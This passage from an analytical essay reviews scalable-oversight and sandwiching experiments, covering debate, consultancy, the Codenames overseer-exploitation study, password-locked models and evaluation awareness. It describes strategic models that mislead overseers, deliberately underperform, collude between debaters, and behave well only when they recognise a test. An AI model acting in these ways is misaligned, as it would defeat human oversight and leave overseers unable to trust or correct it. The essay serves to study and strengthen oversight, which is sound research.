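On MMLU they found the reverse. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they answered correctly and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. Each additional message was associated with a 7% fall in the odds of a correct answer. At that rate, someone with a 75% chance of being right would have a 59% chance after ten more messages. Participants who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues report in the preprint of their paper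 that participants in the replication, too, were less often right when they exchanged more than one turn with the model.

These findings show that many of the correct answers came from questions on which participants did little or no cross-examination, as one would expect if they were answering from knowledge or quickly deferring. The findings don't show that talking to the assistant did harm, because people talk longer about questions they find difficult and would get more of those wrong even if the conversation helped. The statistical evidence is also modest, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 from several related tests.

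On QuALITY, accuracy had no clear relation to the length of the conversation, in either the original data or the replication. Participants could not have answered the questions from memory, because the stories were fictional and too long to finish in the time allowed. They may have had another complementary skill, reading comprehension. One of the preprint's authors read some of the transcripts and thought that people did well because they were better at it than language models were in 2022. In the first transcript he opened, the participant asked the assistant for the passage that supported its answer. The assistant supplied the relevant passage, and the participant saw that it supported a different answer.

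This participant caught an error by checking the model's evidence rather than simply deferring to the model. A defender of sandwiching could fairly call that oversight, but the participant could do it only because she was a better reader than the model, and an overseer of superhuman AI would not have that advantage.

### Two experiments with unfamiliar subjects

If complementary knowledge explains much of the gain, the gain should shrink on questions that overseers can't answer themselves. Recchia and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the translation of Lojban, an artificial language. The model was right on 75% of the questions, so an overseer who always accepted its answer would have scored 75%.

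In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. All of them could talk freely with the model, as in Bowman and colleagues' study. Half first read arguments the model had written for each of the two answers, because considering the alternative is an established way to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Recchia and colleagues predicted that people who had talked with the model would be more accurate than the model itself. The conference paper and the preprint both report that the model was 75% accurate, but the conference paper calls it a version of GPT-3.5 and the preprint calls it a version of GPT-4.

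The second experiment was more demanding. The participants were 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They went through the same steps for every question:

1. They stated how likely they thought each answer was.
2. They read an answer written by a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".
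3. They stated their probabilities again.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI.
5. They gave their final probabilities.

Half of them also received six questions, written by the same model, to guide their research into whether its answer was right. The researchers had reworded the test questions, or had an expert write new ones, so that nobody could find the answers by searching for the text.

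| Experiment | Always accepting the model's answer | People without the extra help | People with the extra help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for both answers | 75% | 69% | 73% |
| Guided research | 75% | 74% | 73% |

No group did better than it would have by always accepting the model's answer. In the first experiment, people who only talked with the model did significantly worse than the model alone. When the model was wrong, people who had read both sides were right more often than the others, but their overall score was still no higher than the model's.

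In the second experiment, the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance. Recchia and colleagues had recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting a gain of about 8%. Scores varied so little between participants that the data are consistent with the guidance adding at most a point or two, at least on questions like these. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with the guidance scored slightly lower, at 72% against 74%, but this difference did not appear again among the 39 people in the second wave.

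The guidance was mediocre, and better guidance might have had a better effect. Legal, medical and language experts examined the suggestions for the 12 questions the model had got wrong, and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure was 55% for suggestions the model had marked as high priority.

After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the answer and their research had given them some useful information. But many of them treated the absence of a contradiction as confirmation, though a person who doesn't know the subject may not recognise a contradiction. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

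The results also show why the choice of baseline matters. Suppose raters working alone score 60% both on the questions an assistant would get right and on those it would get wrong. With the assistant, which is right 75% of the time, they score 90% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Their overall score rises to 75%, which would normally count as a positive result. But their accuracy has halved on the questions where they needed to disagree with the assistant, and they could have scored 75% by always agreeing with it.

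Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing protocols with open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to argue for and the judge sees its argument. They knew of no published test in which human judges using a scalable oversight protocol had outperformed open consultancy with a frontier model. They describe their own version of open consultancy as fairly weak. Fabien Roger, who introduced the term in 2024, meant it to involve a model trained to make its answers convincing, and their model had no such training.

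The experiments tested two simple methods on laypeople with models from 2023, and Recchia and colleagues say the results show little about scalable oversight in general. The results are more relevant to the critics' argument, because they are some evidence that a weak protocol does not pass every test and may well fail when overseers have little knowledge of their own. Success on tasks of this kind would therefore be stronger evidence than the original success on MMLU.

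### Whether the gain should impress anyone

The same issue came up in November 2025 in the comments on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, where Garriga-Alonso cited the sandwiching experiment as evidence that weaker overseers can supervise a stronger model. Another commenter replied that the teams had probably done well because people and AI systems have very complementary skills. He wrote that there is no reason to expect such large gains from working together once AI systems are broadly more competent than people.

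Garriga-Alonso answered that this reversed the purpose, because the people are supposed to gain from the AI's help. He also thought that human and AI skills would remain complementary even when the AI was better. The other commenter asked in what sense they could be complementary if the AI was better at everything.

A person working with a model could outperform the model alone even if it is more accurate than she is in every subject, because it may miss some questions that she gets right. This potential advantage disappears entirely only if the model correctly answers every question that she can, which is a stricter condition than being better on average. But the team's gain cannot exceed the model's error rate, and the person has to recognise the rare cases in which she is right and the model is wrong. If she can't, she will do better by deferring to the model.

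The critic was not impressed that the team beat the model, because people were still stronger in some skills. He saw a better case for being impressed that the team beat people working alone, since the participants had drawn out knowledge they lacked. This is a fair point in the experiment's favour, because Cotra designed sandwiching to find ways of drawing out such knowledge, and the participants managed this to some extent.

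He had doubts about how far even this result would generalise, because experts, or ordinary people with a search engine, might have labelled the assistant's training data. If so, it would be unsurprising that the assistant offered expert knowledge, and its overseers could not have produced that training themselves. He had not been able to find out quickly whether they had.

If the training had used no such labels, he suspected a different explanation. The text a language model first learns from contains many examples of experts answering questions correctly, so a suitable prompt or a little further training can get the model to answer as an expert would. That text contains no examples from superhuman experts, so a method that works by getting the model to imitate experts it has already learned from might fail above human level.

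This second explanation is speculative, and the experiment cannot test it, but it does show a weakness in using the gain over unassisted people as evidence. The assistant in the experiment could help because human experts had already written down much of what it needed to know. A superhuman system would need to tell its overseers things that nobody has written down.

One of the authors of Recchia and colleagues' preprint joined the discussion and strongly endorsed the explanation from complementary skills.

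Complementary skills are a flaw in the evidence, but Bridgers, Jain and colleagues treat them as a resource for oversight. They argue that people and AI systems have different strengths, so combining them, for instance by giving human raters an AI assistant, should in principle produce better judgements than either would make alone. This is a good reason to expect sandwiching methods to help with systems that surpass people only in some domains. It supports plans that need oversight to work up to roughly human level, such as Leike's, more than plans that need it to work on systems better than people at everything.

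### Hidden texts as a stand-in for expertise

Experimenters need an overseer who knows less than the model. Finding questions that experts can answer but the overseers can't is slow and expensive. Giving the model a text that the overseer can't see is much easier. Timed QuALITY did this partially, because participants could read some of the story. Several of the best-known debate experiments withheld the text completely.

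Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the QuALITY stories again. People who had read a story argued about it before judges who could read only the short quotations the arguers showed them. Judges chose the correct answer from two options 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single person argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time.

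In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate. Software checked the models' quotations against the story, so the judge knew which were genuine. After a debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker language models acting as judges 76%. Without a debate, they scored 60% and 48% on the same kind of question, where guessing gives 50%. The judges had almost no information of their own, so nearly all of the gain came from what the debaters showed them. Recchia and colleagues report that when there was only a single consultant, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

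In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weak language models as judges. They kept the tasks in which a text was hidden from the judge and added others, including mathematics, coding and logic, in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was less capable. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was assigned an answer to argue for. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the text was hidden, but the results were mixed on the other tasks.

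This comparison is the best evidence that hidden texts favour debate. A genuine quotation can turn a question about a story the judge hasn't read into a question about two sentences she can read for herself, which takes only ordinary comprehension. If the judge lacks ability rather than access to the text, she may have all the evidence and still not understand it. For example, a judge who can't follow a proof gains little from seeing the line that contains the mistake.

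The comparison with consultancy is also weaker evidence than it looks. A consultant who must defend an assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always agrees will score 50%. A model that chooses its own answer may be right 90% of the time, so a judge who always agrees with it will score 90%, more than judges achieved with debate in either of the studies on stories. Kenton and colleagues tried this variant, called open consultancy, and found that debate still persuaded judges of wrong answers less often. But Recchia and colleagues interpret the overall results of both that study and their own as showing that even a simple form of open consultancy is hard to beat reliably.

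Assigning answers produces as many wrong answers as right ones, so the study can measure both kinds of error equally well. But it leaves out judges who know from experience that the model is usually right and therefore tend to trust it. Recchia and colleagues designed their second experiment to include that tendency, which would presumably be even stronger in people overseeing a superhuman system.

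Much of today's oversight is difficult because there is too much to read, as with the long transcripts that Hubinger mentioned. Hiding the text from the overseer is a reasonable way to simulate this difficulty, so results on QuALITY may transfer well to such work. The results are weaker evidence about transcripts that reviewers would not understand even with unlimited time.

Newer work has begun to use gaps in skill instead, as with the questions on law, surgery and Lojban. *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on helping human raters check facts, gives another example. The raters were worse at fact-checking than their AI assistant, which was worse than expert fact-checkers, and the aim was for the raters and assistant together to match the experts. This is a sandwich in Cotra's original sense because the raters lacked a skill, not a document that had been hidden from them. The speaker named trust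 as one of the main difficulties, since raters could rely on the assistant too much or too little.

### The supply of questions that experimenters can check

Defenders answer part of this criticism by arguing that a first experiment has to use questions whose answers somebody can check, or nobody could tell whether the protocol had worked. Hubinger makes a similar argument in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* for studying models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Because the researchers know what misbehaviour they trained in, they can measure whether a method finds or fixes it, and then try to generalise to cases where they don't know what is wrong.

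The defence justifies using an answer key, because experimenters need to be able to check the result, but it doesn't justify choosing questions that the overseers can answer. The test is more informative if the overseers can't check the result themselves. Recchia and colleagues had an agreed answer to every question and still found topics that few of their participants knew. Experimenters can also keep the answers secret until the end, choose unfamiliar formats, and report whether the team did better than simple deference would.

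The design also needs a model that falls short of the experts, which has become harder to arrange. By 2026, frontier models scored close to the maximum on many of the expert-level tests that researchers would once have used. If a model already matches the experts on a test, the experts can't serve as the more capable group, and the model makes too few mistakes for overseers to catch.

In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the model got 12 of 48 questions wrong. Participants spent 20 minutes on each question, or about 16 hours of research each. If the model were right 97% of the time, experimenters would need 400 questions to get 12 mistakes, and each participant would need about 133 hours. A participant who always deferred to that model would score 97%, so even a perfect overseer could do only three percentage points better.

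Experimenters can work around this problem in several ways, each with drawbacks. They can supervise an older model, but the result then applies to a system less like the ones that worry critics. They can hide information from the overseer or assign the model wrong answers to defend, but those designs have limits too. They can write harder questions, but fewer people can write and check them, and the specialists who can are more likely to disagree.

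Models that score high on tests may still fall short of experts on long projects without a single right answer, such as designing a study or advising a patient over several months. These projects are close to the fuzzy tasks for which Cotra proposed sandwiching. Experimenters who use them will have no answer key, so they will have to pay expert evaluators, whom Bowman and colleagues left out, to judge each piece of work.

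## Cooperative models and models that try to mislead

A supervised model is cooperative if it is not trying to mislead its overseer or to hide what it can do. According to the critics' third premise, sandwiching experiments have used only cooperative models, so their successes leave open how a protocol would cope with a model that works against it. This describes the first experiment fairly well but some later ones less well, because a model can fall short of cooperation in different ways:

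- An honest model tries to help, and makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly.
- An assigned advocate argues for a wrong answer because the experimenters told it to.
- An approval-trained model need not intend to fool anyone, but its training rewarded whatever an overseer approved, including the errors she missed.
- A strategic model misleads in pursuit of an aim of its own. It expects people to check its work and takes this into account when it decides whether to mislead them.

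Bowman and colleagues used a mostly honest assistant, as did Recchia and colleagues. In debate and consultancy experiments, advocates argue for positions they are assigned. An experiment based on the party game Codenames, described below, used a model trained for approval and then rewarded it for fooling its overseer. None of these experiments included a strategic model.

Real models can fit more than one description. The assistant in the first experiment had learned from other people's ratings, and its behaviour showed some signs of this. Bowman and colleagues report that it could be overly deferential and go along with participants' misunderstandings. One participant complained of its "inventing plausible context to sell the answer to me". But nobody had trained it on the verdicts of the people supervising it.

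### What an honest model makes easy

Participants in that experiment caught errors with methods that depended on the assistant not trying to mislead them. One was to reset the conversation and ask again, which works only if the mistakes vary between conversations. If an assistant gives a certain wrong answer in a random 30% of conversations, a user who asks in three new conversations will get that answer all three times only 2.7% of the time. But an assistant that was trying to mislead the user could give it every time.

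The assistant also changed its assumptions when participants corrected it, and in at least one conversation it gave them a passage that contradicted its answer. A strategic model could instead defend its mistakes and choose a different passage.

An honest model doesn't deliberately withhold information. Participants got better answers by first asking for definitions and separate facts, or by having the assistant write out its steps. If a model underperforms on purpose, better questions may not produce better answers, and the overseer may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the ability to do the task or is failing deliberately.

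Some checks, such as searching the story on the reading task, depend less on the model's good faith. A strategic model could steer participants towards misleading passages, but it could not change the story. Success from such checks should therefore transfer better than success from noticing that the assistant contradicted itself.

### Advocates for the wrong answer

Defenders can reply that some protocols build in adversarial behavior. In debate, one side must make the best case for a wrong answer. In market-making, a variant of debate, a single model looks for the arguments that will most change a judge's belief. Bowman and colleagues point out that even a normally helpful model is likely to behave in a misaligned way under such rules, which makes the experiment an especially hard and realistic test of the human judges.

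The reply is correct for this part of the research, where the models did not always try to give the right answer. The judges faced capable arguments for falsehoods, and when they heard only one advocate, stronger advocates misled them more often.

But an assigned advocate doesn't choose when to deceive. Suppose a judge sees through 90% of the wrong answers that experimenters tell an advocate to defend. The advocate has to defend even the hopeless ones. A strategic model that could predict the judge's verdicts would lie only when she would believe it, so she would catch none of its lies.

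A strategic model could also lie much less often than a consultant with assigned answers. Suppose it lies once in 1,000 answers, and the judge rejects 90% of its lies and 10% of its honest answers. Then only about one in 112 of the answers she rejects is a lie, and she may well stop taking her suspicions seriously.

An opposing model's strength also depends on how experimenters get it to argue. Bowman and colleagues note that telling a model to argue a side only approximates debate, because the full protocol trains the two sides with opposing incentives. A model that is only told to argue a side may do so less cunningly than one rewarded for winning during training.

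Debate has an advantage over consultancy here, because a second advocate of equal ability gains by exposing a lie that the judge would otherwise have to find alone. This works only if the second advocate tries to win. Two copies of a strategic model might serve their shared aim better by not exposing each other's lies. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues requires evidence that models are not holding back in this way.

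### A model rewarded for fooling its overseer

Experimenters can create stronger opposition by rewarding a model for exploiting its overseer's mistakes. One group of researchers did this with a simplified version of Codenames, in which one player gives a one-word clue and a partner guesses which words it refers to. Each game had six good words and four bad ones. The guesser was a fixed program that picked words in order of similarity to the clue and stopped at the first bad one. The true score was the number of good words it had picked by then.

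The clue-giver was a small language model with seven billion parameters, and the researchers trained it to earn a high reward from an overseer. The overseer was also a program, so they could give it known flaws:

- A lazy overseer ignored two of the six good words, and sometimes scored a clue too low.
- A negligent overseer ignored two of the four bad words, and sometimes scored a clue too high.
- A biased overseer considered every word but halved the similarity of two bad words to the clue, which also led to scores that were too high.

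They compared three protocols. In the plain one, the overseer estimated the score without help. In their version of consultancy, the model named the words it was aiming at, and the overseer judged only whether the guesser would pick them all. In the critiques protocol, a second model also claimed that the guesser would pick some bad word before one of the named words, and the overseer judged whether any such claim was right.

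The researchers first trained the clue-giver for the overseer's approval alone. They then trained it with an added incentive, which grew with the gap between the flawed overseer's reward and the reward a flawless overseer would have given. These are the true scores over 4,096 test games, with approval alone before the slash and the added incentive after it:

| Overseer | Plain | Consultancy | Critiques |
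|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 3.29 / 3.29 | 3.11 / 3.11 | 2.95 / 2.87 |
| Lazy | 3.06 / 2.71 | 3.11 / 3.11 | 2.95 / 2.87 |
| Negligent | 2.78 / 1.73 | 2.70 / 2.35 | 2.95 / 2.87 |
| Biased | 2.69 / 1.46 | 2.76 / 2.38 | 2.60 / 2.40 |

Under the plain protocol, a negligent overseer led to a loss of about half a point when the model trained for approval alone, and about one and a half points with the added incentive. The overseer's estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00, so someone who relied on it would have missed most of the damage. Testing with approval alone would have made this overseer look mediocre, without showing how severely a model could exploit it if it had a reason to.

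Consultancy fully compensated for laziness, because the overseer no longer had to go through the good words. The critiques protocol also compensated for negligence, because the second model looked for the dangerous bad words. Neither compensated for bias, because the overseer still made the final comparison. Under the critiques protocol, verdicts with a biased overseer were right 72% of the time, and 65% with the added incentive, compared with 91% with an unbiased one.

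The researchers acknowledge that their code guaranteed which flaws each protocol would cover. The experiment therefore illustrates how a protocol can help by taking over a step the overseer does badly, but it doesn't show that real protocols do this for people. Human flaws are also harder to list than two skipped words.

The code did not determine how far a model would exploit the remaining flaws, and the results on this are probably too reassuring. With a biased overseer and critiques, the added incentive lowered the trained model's true score by only 0.2 points. When the researchers replaced the model with a direct search, which sampled eight possible clues and chose among those with the highest reward, the same incentive lowered the score from 2.25 to 1.16. They were unsure why, but suspected that the search was exploiting noise in the similarity measure. A protocol can therefore look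 robust because the model testing it is not very good at finding its weaknesses.

The game also gave critics unusually little room to mislead. A commenter observed that the best possible criticism always named the bad word that determined the true score. In open-ended work, a critic can raise an objection that sounds serious and is hard to answer even when the work is sound. One of the researchers thought the biased overseer already accounted for this, since it could give a criticism too much weight.

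In 2021 comments on Cotra's draft, Hubinger said he expected ordinary training to be too simple a process to outwit a good overseer most of the time, but he did not expect the same of a deceptive model. He thought people would already have lost if a model was actively trying to trick their inspection tools, and he hoped to use such tools during training to avoid producing such a model. On this view, a protocol that works on approval-trained models could be valuable even if it fails against strategic ones, because it might help developers avoid producing them.

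### Models that hold back what they can do

One result in the Codenames experiment resembles deliberate underperformance. With a lazy overseer and no help, the added incentive lowered the true score from 3.06 to 2.71, but the share of the overseer's estimates that were correct rose from 49% to 66%. The overseer had been underrating good clues, and the model learned to give clues closer to the overseer's low expectations. An accurate overseer is therefore not enough if the model could have done better work.

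Researchers have studied the problem more directly by training models to do poor work unless the prompt contains a password. They know how well such a model performs with the password, so they can measure how much of that ability a method recovers without it. Training on a few high-quality demonstrations usually restored the hidden ability, and the improvement carried over well to other domains. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens a model's own high-scoring attempts, also worked unless the model's initial work was extremely weak.

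These are positive results with models that do not cooperate, and they count against the idea that success always depends on a willing model. But they don't show that a weak overseer could achieve the same. The demonstrations were good ones, and an overseer who lacks the relevant skill may be unable to provide them. A sandwiching version would use demonstrations or verdicts from someone less able than the model, and measure

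share of hidden ability recovered = (score after training − score when holding back) ÷ (full score − score when holding back)

Suppose a model scores 95% at its best and 60% when it holds back, and the overseer's labels are right 75% of the time. If training on those labels raises the model's score to 80%, it has recovered 20 of the 35 points lost by holding back, or 57%, and the model now does better than the overseer. Outside an experiment, nobody would know that the model could score 95%, and the overseer might take 80% to be its limit.

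Reinforcement learning does not require demonstrations, but the model must sometimes produce good work for training to reinforce. If a model does its best work once in 100 attempts, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly include some. If it does so once in a million attempts, the chance that 1,000 will include any is about 0.1%. The overseer must also recognise good work. When good attempts are rare, most of the attempts she approves may be bad, even if she rarely approves a bad one. If the bad attempts she approves share a feature, training may reinforce that feature instead of good work.

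A password-locked model also differs from a strategic one in that it does poor work out of habit and has no reason to protect the habit. A strategic model might try to hide its abilities during the training meant to reveal them, for example by never making the good attempts that training would strengthen.

### How persuasive models have become

A model can mislead an overseer more easily if it argues better than anyone she is used to hearing. Even honest explanations can do harm. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which an AI system's explanations made people trust it too much and lowered the accuracy of the human-AI team. Their own experiment used a 2022 model as the assistant, and later models are much more persuasive.

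*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people across 18,978 conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message and rated it again. The AI models moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them did not clearly make them more persuasive.

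When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, it lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters. The limits reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Without them, it wrote about 294 words per message. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Thirteen averages are too few to establish what caused the variation, but the experiment with limits also suggests that the number of claims matters.

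The listeners' failure to notice false claims is more worrying for oversight. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot.

The participants' task differed from judging a factual answer, because they were reporting opinions on political questions with no correct answer and heard no opposing advocate. The models were also following an instruction to persuade. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about an issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among the less informed. This gives some reason to expect expert judges to resist persuasion better, but an overseer of superhuman AI would often be among the less informed.

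The results also suggest, as a safeguard, limiting how much a model can write. An equal word limit in a debate prevents either side from winning by writing more, and a consultancy can limit its single advocate too. Success in a short, slow exchange would then be weak evidence that oversight would work in unrestricted conversation with the same model.

Yudkowsky's warning about AI that can model people in detail may therefore have been too narrow. The AI limited to human speed and length presumably understood its listeners as well as the unlimited one did, yet it had no advantage over the debaters. Models can be more persuasive than skilled people by producing more claims, even if they don't understand listeners any better.

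When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would do little to protect an overseer who has to approve an action right after hearing the argument for it.

### Models that recognise a test

A strategic model has a reason to behave well when it expects someone to check its answers. Yudkowsky's idea of checking a method with people who are hard to fool assumed that the system did not anticipate such people. That assumption was reasonable for the models of the time but has since become doubtful.

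In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. A model's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real-use transcript, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three families of closed models, the newest scored highest.

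The models recognised many kinds of tests, including exam questions. On a multilingual version of MMLU, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled between 60% and nearly all of the transcripts as tests, depending on how the researchers asked. Overseers who ask about an exam question in their own words may make it look more natural, but a model could still recognise the test from its content.

The exact ranking of the models is less reliable than the general finding. Which model wrote a real-use transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed, which is enough to change the ranking. The researchers also used publicly available conversations, which may differ from what a developer's users send.

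A model that recognises a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or act on that knowledge. Li and colleagues measured neither, and they had to assume that the models answered honestly. But they cite studies in which strengthening or suppressing a model's internal signs of test awareness changed its safety-relevant behaviour. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now distinguish tests from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly.

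Even a well-designed sandwiching experiment could be nearly uninformative about strategic models if they can recognise the test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good protocol passes 90% of the time. A bad protocol passes 20% of the time if a strategic model tries to defeat it, and 90% if the model recognises the test and behaves honestly. If the model never recognises the test, a pass is 4.5 times as likely for the good protocol as for the bad one. If it recognises the test 80% of the time, the bad protocol passes 76% of the time and the ratio falls to about 1.2.

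Experimenters can reduce the problem by rewarding the model for fooling the overseer, as in the Codenames experiment. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, it loses reward, so training should still push it to exploit the overseer's weaknesses. This would not work on a strategic model that accepted less reward to keep those weaknesses hidden.

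## Whether negative results are more informative than positive ones

A model that recognises a test can make a bad protocol pass by behaving well. To make a good protocol fail, it would have to misbehave while people are watching, which it usually has less reason to do. Failures may therefore be harder to fake than successes. Critics of sandwiching also have a more general reason to give failures more weight. A protocol that fails on easy tasks with a helpful model should also fail under harder conditions, but success on those tasks is expected and so is weaker evidence of how the protocol would perform under harder ones.

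Some evidence supports the first half of this argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of oversight in four games, including debate, the party game Mafia and a search for hidden flaws in code. Every protocol in that study succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

The online post *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* replies to an essay which claims that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next. The post predicts that AI below roughly human level will be easy to steer, but expresses concern about AI above that level. It says that weak systems' success at overseeing other weak systems was already predicted, so this success "doesn't provide a lot of evidence" about superhuman ones. The post asks for an argument that a weaker system can control a much stronger one.

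A result can be informative even to someone who predicted it, because people who disagree may have predicted it with more confidence. Suppose optimists gave weak systems a 99% chance of success and pessimists gave them 95%. Someone who thinks the optimists have a 30% chance of being right should raise that estimate only to about 31% after a success, a change small enough to reasonably ignore. A failure would lower the estimate to about 8%, but on these numbers only about one test in 26 should fail.

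Sandwiching experiments fail much more often than the author's prediction would suggest, but that prediction was about whether weak systems could oversee each other without killing everyone. Helping people judge answers better than they could alone is much harder, and Recchia and colleagues found no overall benefit from either method they tested.

### Why nobody may count only the failures

In the first section's worked example, a researcher gives a protocol a 30% chance of scaling to superhuman AI. A protocol that would scale passes the experiment 90% of the time, and one that wouldn't scale passes 70% of the time, so a pass raises her estimate to about 36%.

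The probability that the protocol would scale and fails the test is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and the probability that it would not scale and fails is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. After a failure, her estimate that the protocol would scale falls from 30% to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.21), or 12.5%. That is a drop of 17.5 points, while a pass raises her estimate by only about 5.5. On these numbers, the critics are right that failures are more informative.

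But a pass is also more likely. She expects one 76% of the time and a failure 24% of the time, and the average of her two possible estimates, weighted by these probabilities, is

0.76 × 35.5% + 0.24 × 12.5% = 30%

This is her starting estimate, and the average must always equal it. If she expected the experiment to lower her estimate on average, she would have a reason to lower it before running the experiment.

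Suppose she lowered her estimate to 12.5% after a failure but left it at 30% after a pass. Her average estimate after the experiment would be about 26%, so she would expect to become more pessimistic whatever the truth was. This error would become serious over many experiments. Even a protocol that would scale fails one test in ten. After nine passes and one failure, her estimate should be about 58%, but it would be 12.5% if she counted only the failure.

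The 58% figure depends on the ten tests being independent, and critics could fairly object to that assumption. If all ten used the same favourable kind of task, the later passes would add little evidence to the first. Similarly, ten failures with the same badly written instructions would be little more informative than one.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, makes a similar objection about evidence on alignment in general. His example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot whose strange behaviour alarmed many people in 2023. He argues that people who became more worried because of Sydney should become less worried when later chatbots behave well. He thinks some people want to learn a lot from failures of alignment and nothing from successes, which likely violates the rules of probability.

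This objection means that successes must count for something, but each can still count for less than a failure. In the example, it takes four or five passes to offset one failure. A critic can therefore accept Carlsmith's point and still call positive results weak evidence, as long as he lets many weak but independent results add up.

### Easy tests and hard tests

The two possible updates, weighted by their probabilities, must cancel out, so the less likely result always moves the estimate further. In the example, a pass is about three times as likely as a failure, so a failure moves the estimate about three times as far. Failures are more informative here because the test is easy, while passes are more informative on a hard test.

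Suppose the overseers have to judge an unfamiliar subject, and the model earns a reward for fooling them. A protocol that would scale now has a 40% chance of passing, and one that would not has a 20% chance. These are the results for both tests, starting from 30%:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing, if the protocol would scale | 90% | 40% |
| Chance of passing, if it would not | 70% | 20% |
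| Overall chance of a pass | 76% | 26% |
| Estimate after a pass | 36% | 46% |
| Estimate after a failure | 12.5% | 24% |

On the hard test, a pass raises the estimate by about 16 points and a failure lowers it by about 6. Someone who dismisses successes on easy tasks should therefore give substantial weight to a success on a hard one and little weight to a failure.

The hard test and the easier one are equally informative overall. Each moves the estimate by an average of 8.4 points, because in both a protocol that would scale is 20 points more likely to pass than one that would not. To learn more, experimenters have to widen that gap. Making a test harder widens it only if the pass rate falls more for bad protocols than for good ones.

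The critics' argument also assumes that experimenters can tell which conditions are easy. That assumption is questionable because a weak model may be easy to supervise but bad at helping its overseer. Experiments with debate show that this matters.

### Debates that did not help readers

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested the simplest form of debate with people in every role. Fourteen freelance writers read stories from a draft of QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, in at most 500 characters, with one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned 10 cents when a judge chose a right answer they had defended, and 50 cents when a judge chose a wrong answer they had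 defended.

The judges were 194 people recruited online, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose between the two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the arguments as well. About half the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried readers and people who had finished the story. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations and 71.7% with the arguments as well. On the other questions too, the quotations improved accuracy but adding the arguments did not.

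Parrish and colleagues wrote that this was not strong evidence against debate in general. The two writers had argued independently, so neither had pointed out the flaws in the other's case. Later that year, the group tested whether replies would help, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Ten writers added counter-arguments to the existing arguments. The researchers kept the better half of 32 judges from a pilot study and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. These are the results when judges had only a weak incentive to abstain if they were unsure:

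| What judges saw with the story and quotations | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments, first judgement | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| No arguments, second judgement | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

Judges were slightly less accurate with the arguments, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid better than answering when a judge was less than 75% confident. Judges abstained on 20% to 26% of the questions and answered 82% to 83% of the rest correctly, whether or not they saw the arguments.

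Poorly written arguments are an unlikely explanation for the negative result. Members of the research team rated a sample of the arguments on whether a better case was possible, and each type averaged above 7 out of 10. Most of the counter-arguments also addressed the argument they were meant to rebut.

By the critics' reasoning, these failures should count heavily against debate, because the task was ordinary reading, the debaters were people of ordinary ability, and the judges could look at the text themselves. Yet within two years, debate had succeeded on stories from the same collection.

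### Why later debates succeeded

Michael and colleagues found that judges did better after debates between people than after consultancies, and Khan and colleagues found the same with AI debaters. Michael and colleagues point to three differences between their experiment and earlier ones.

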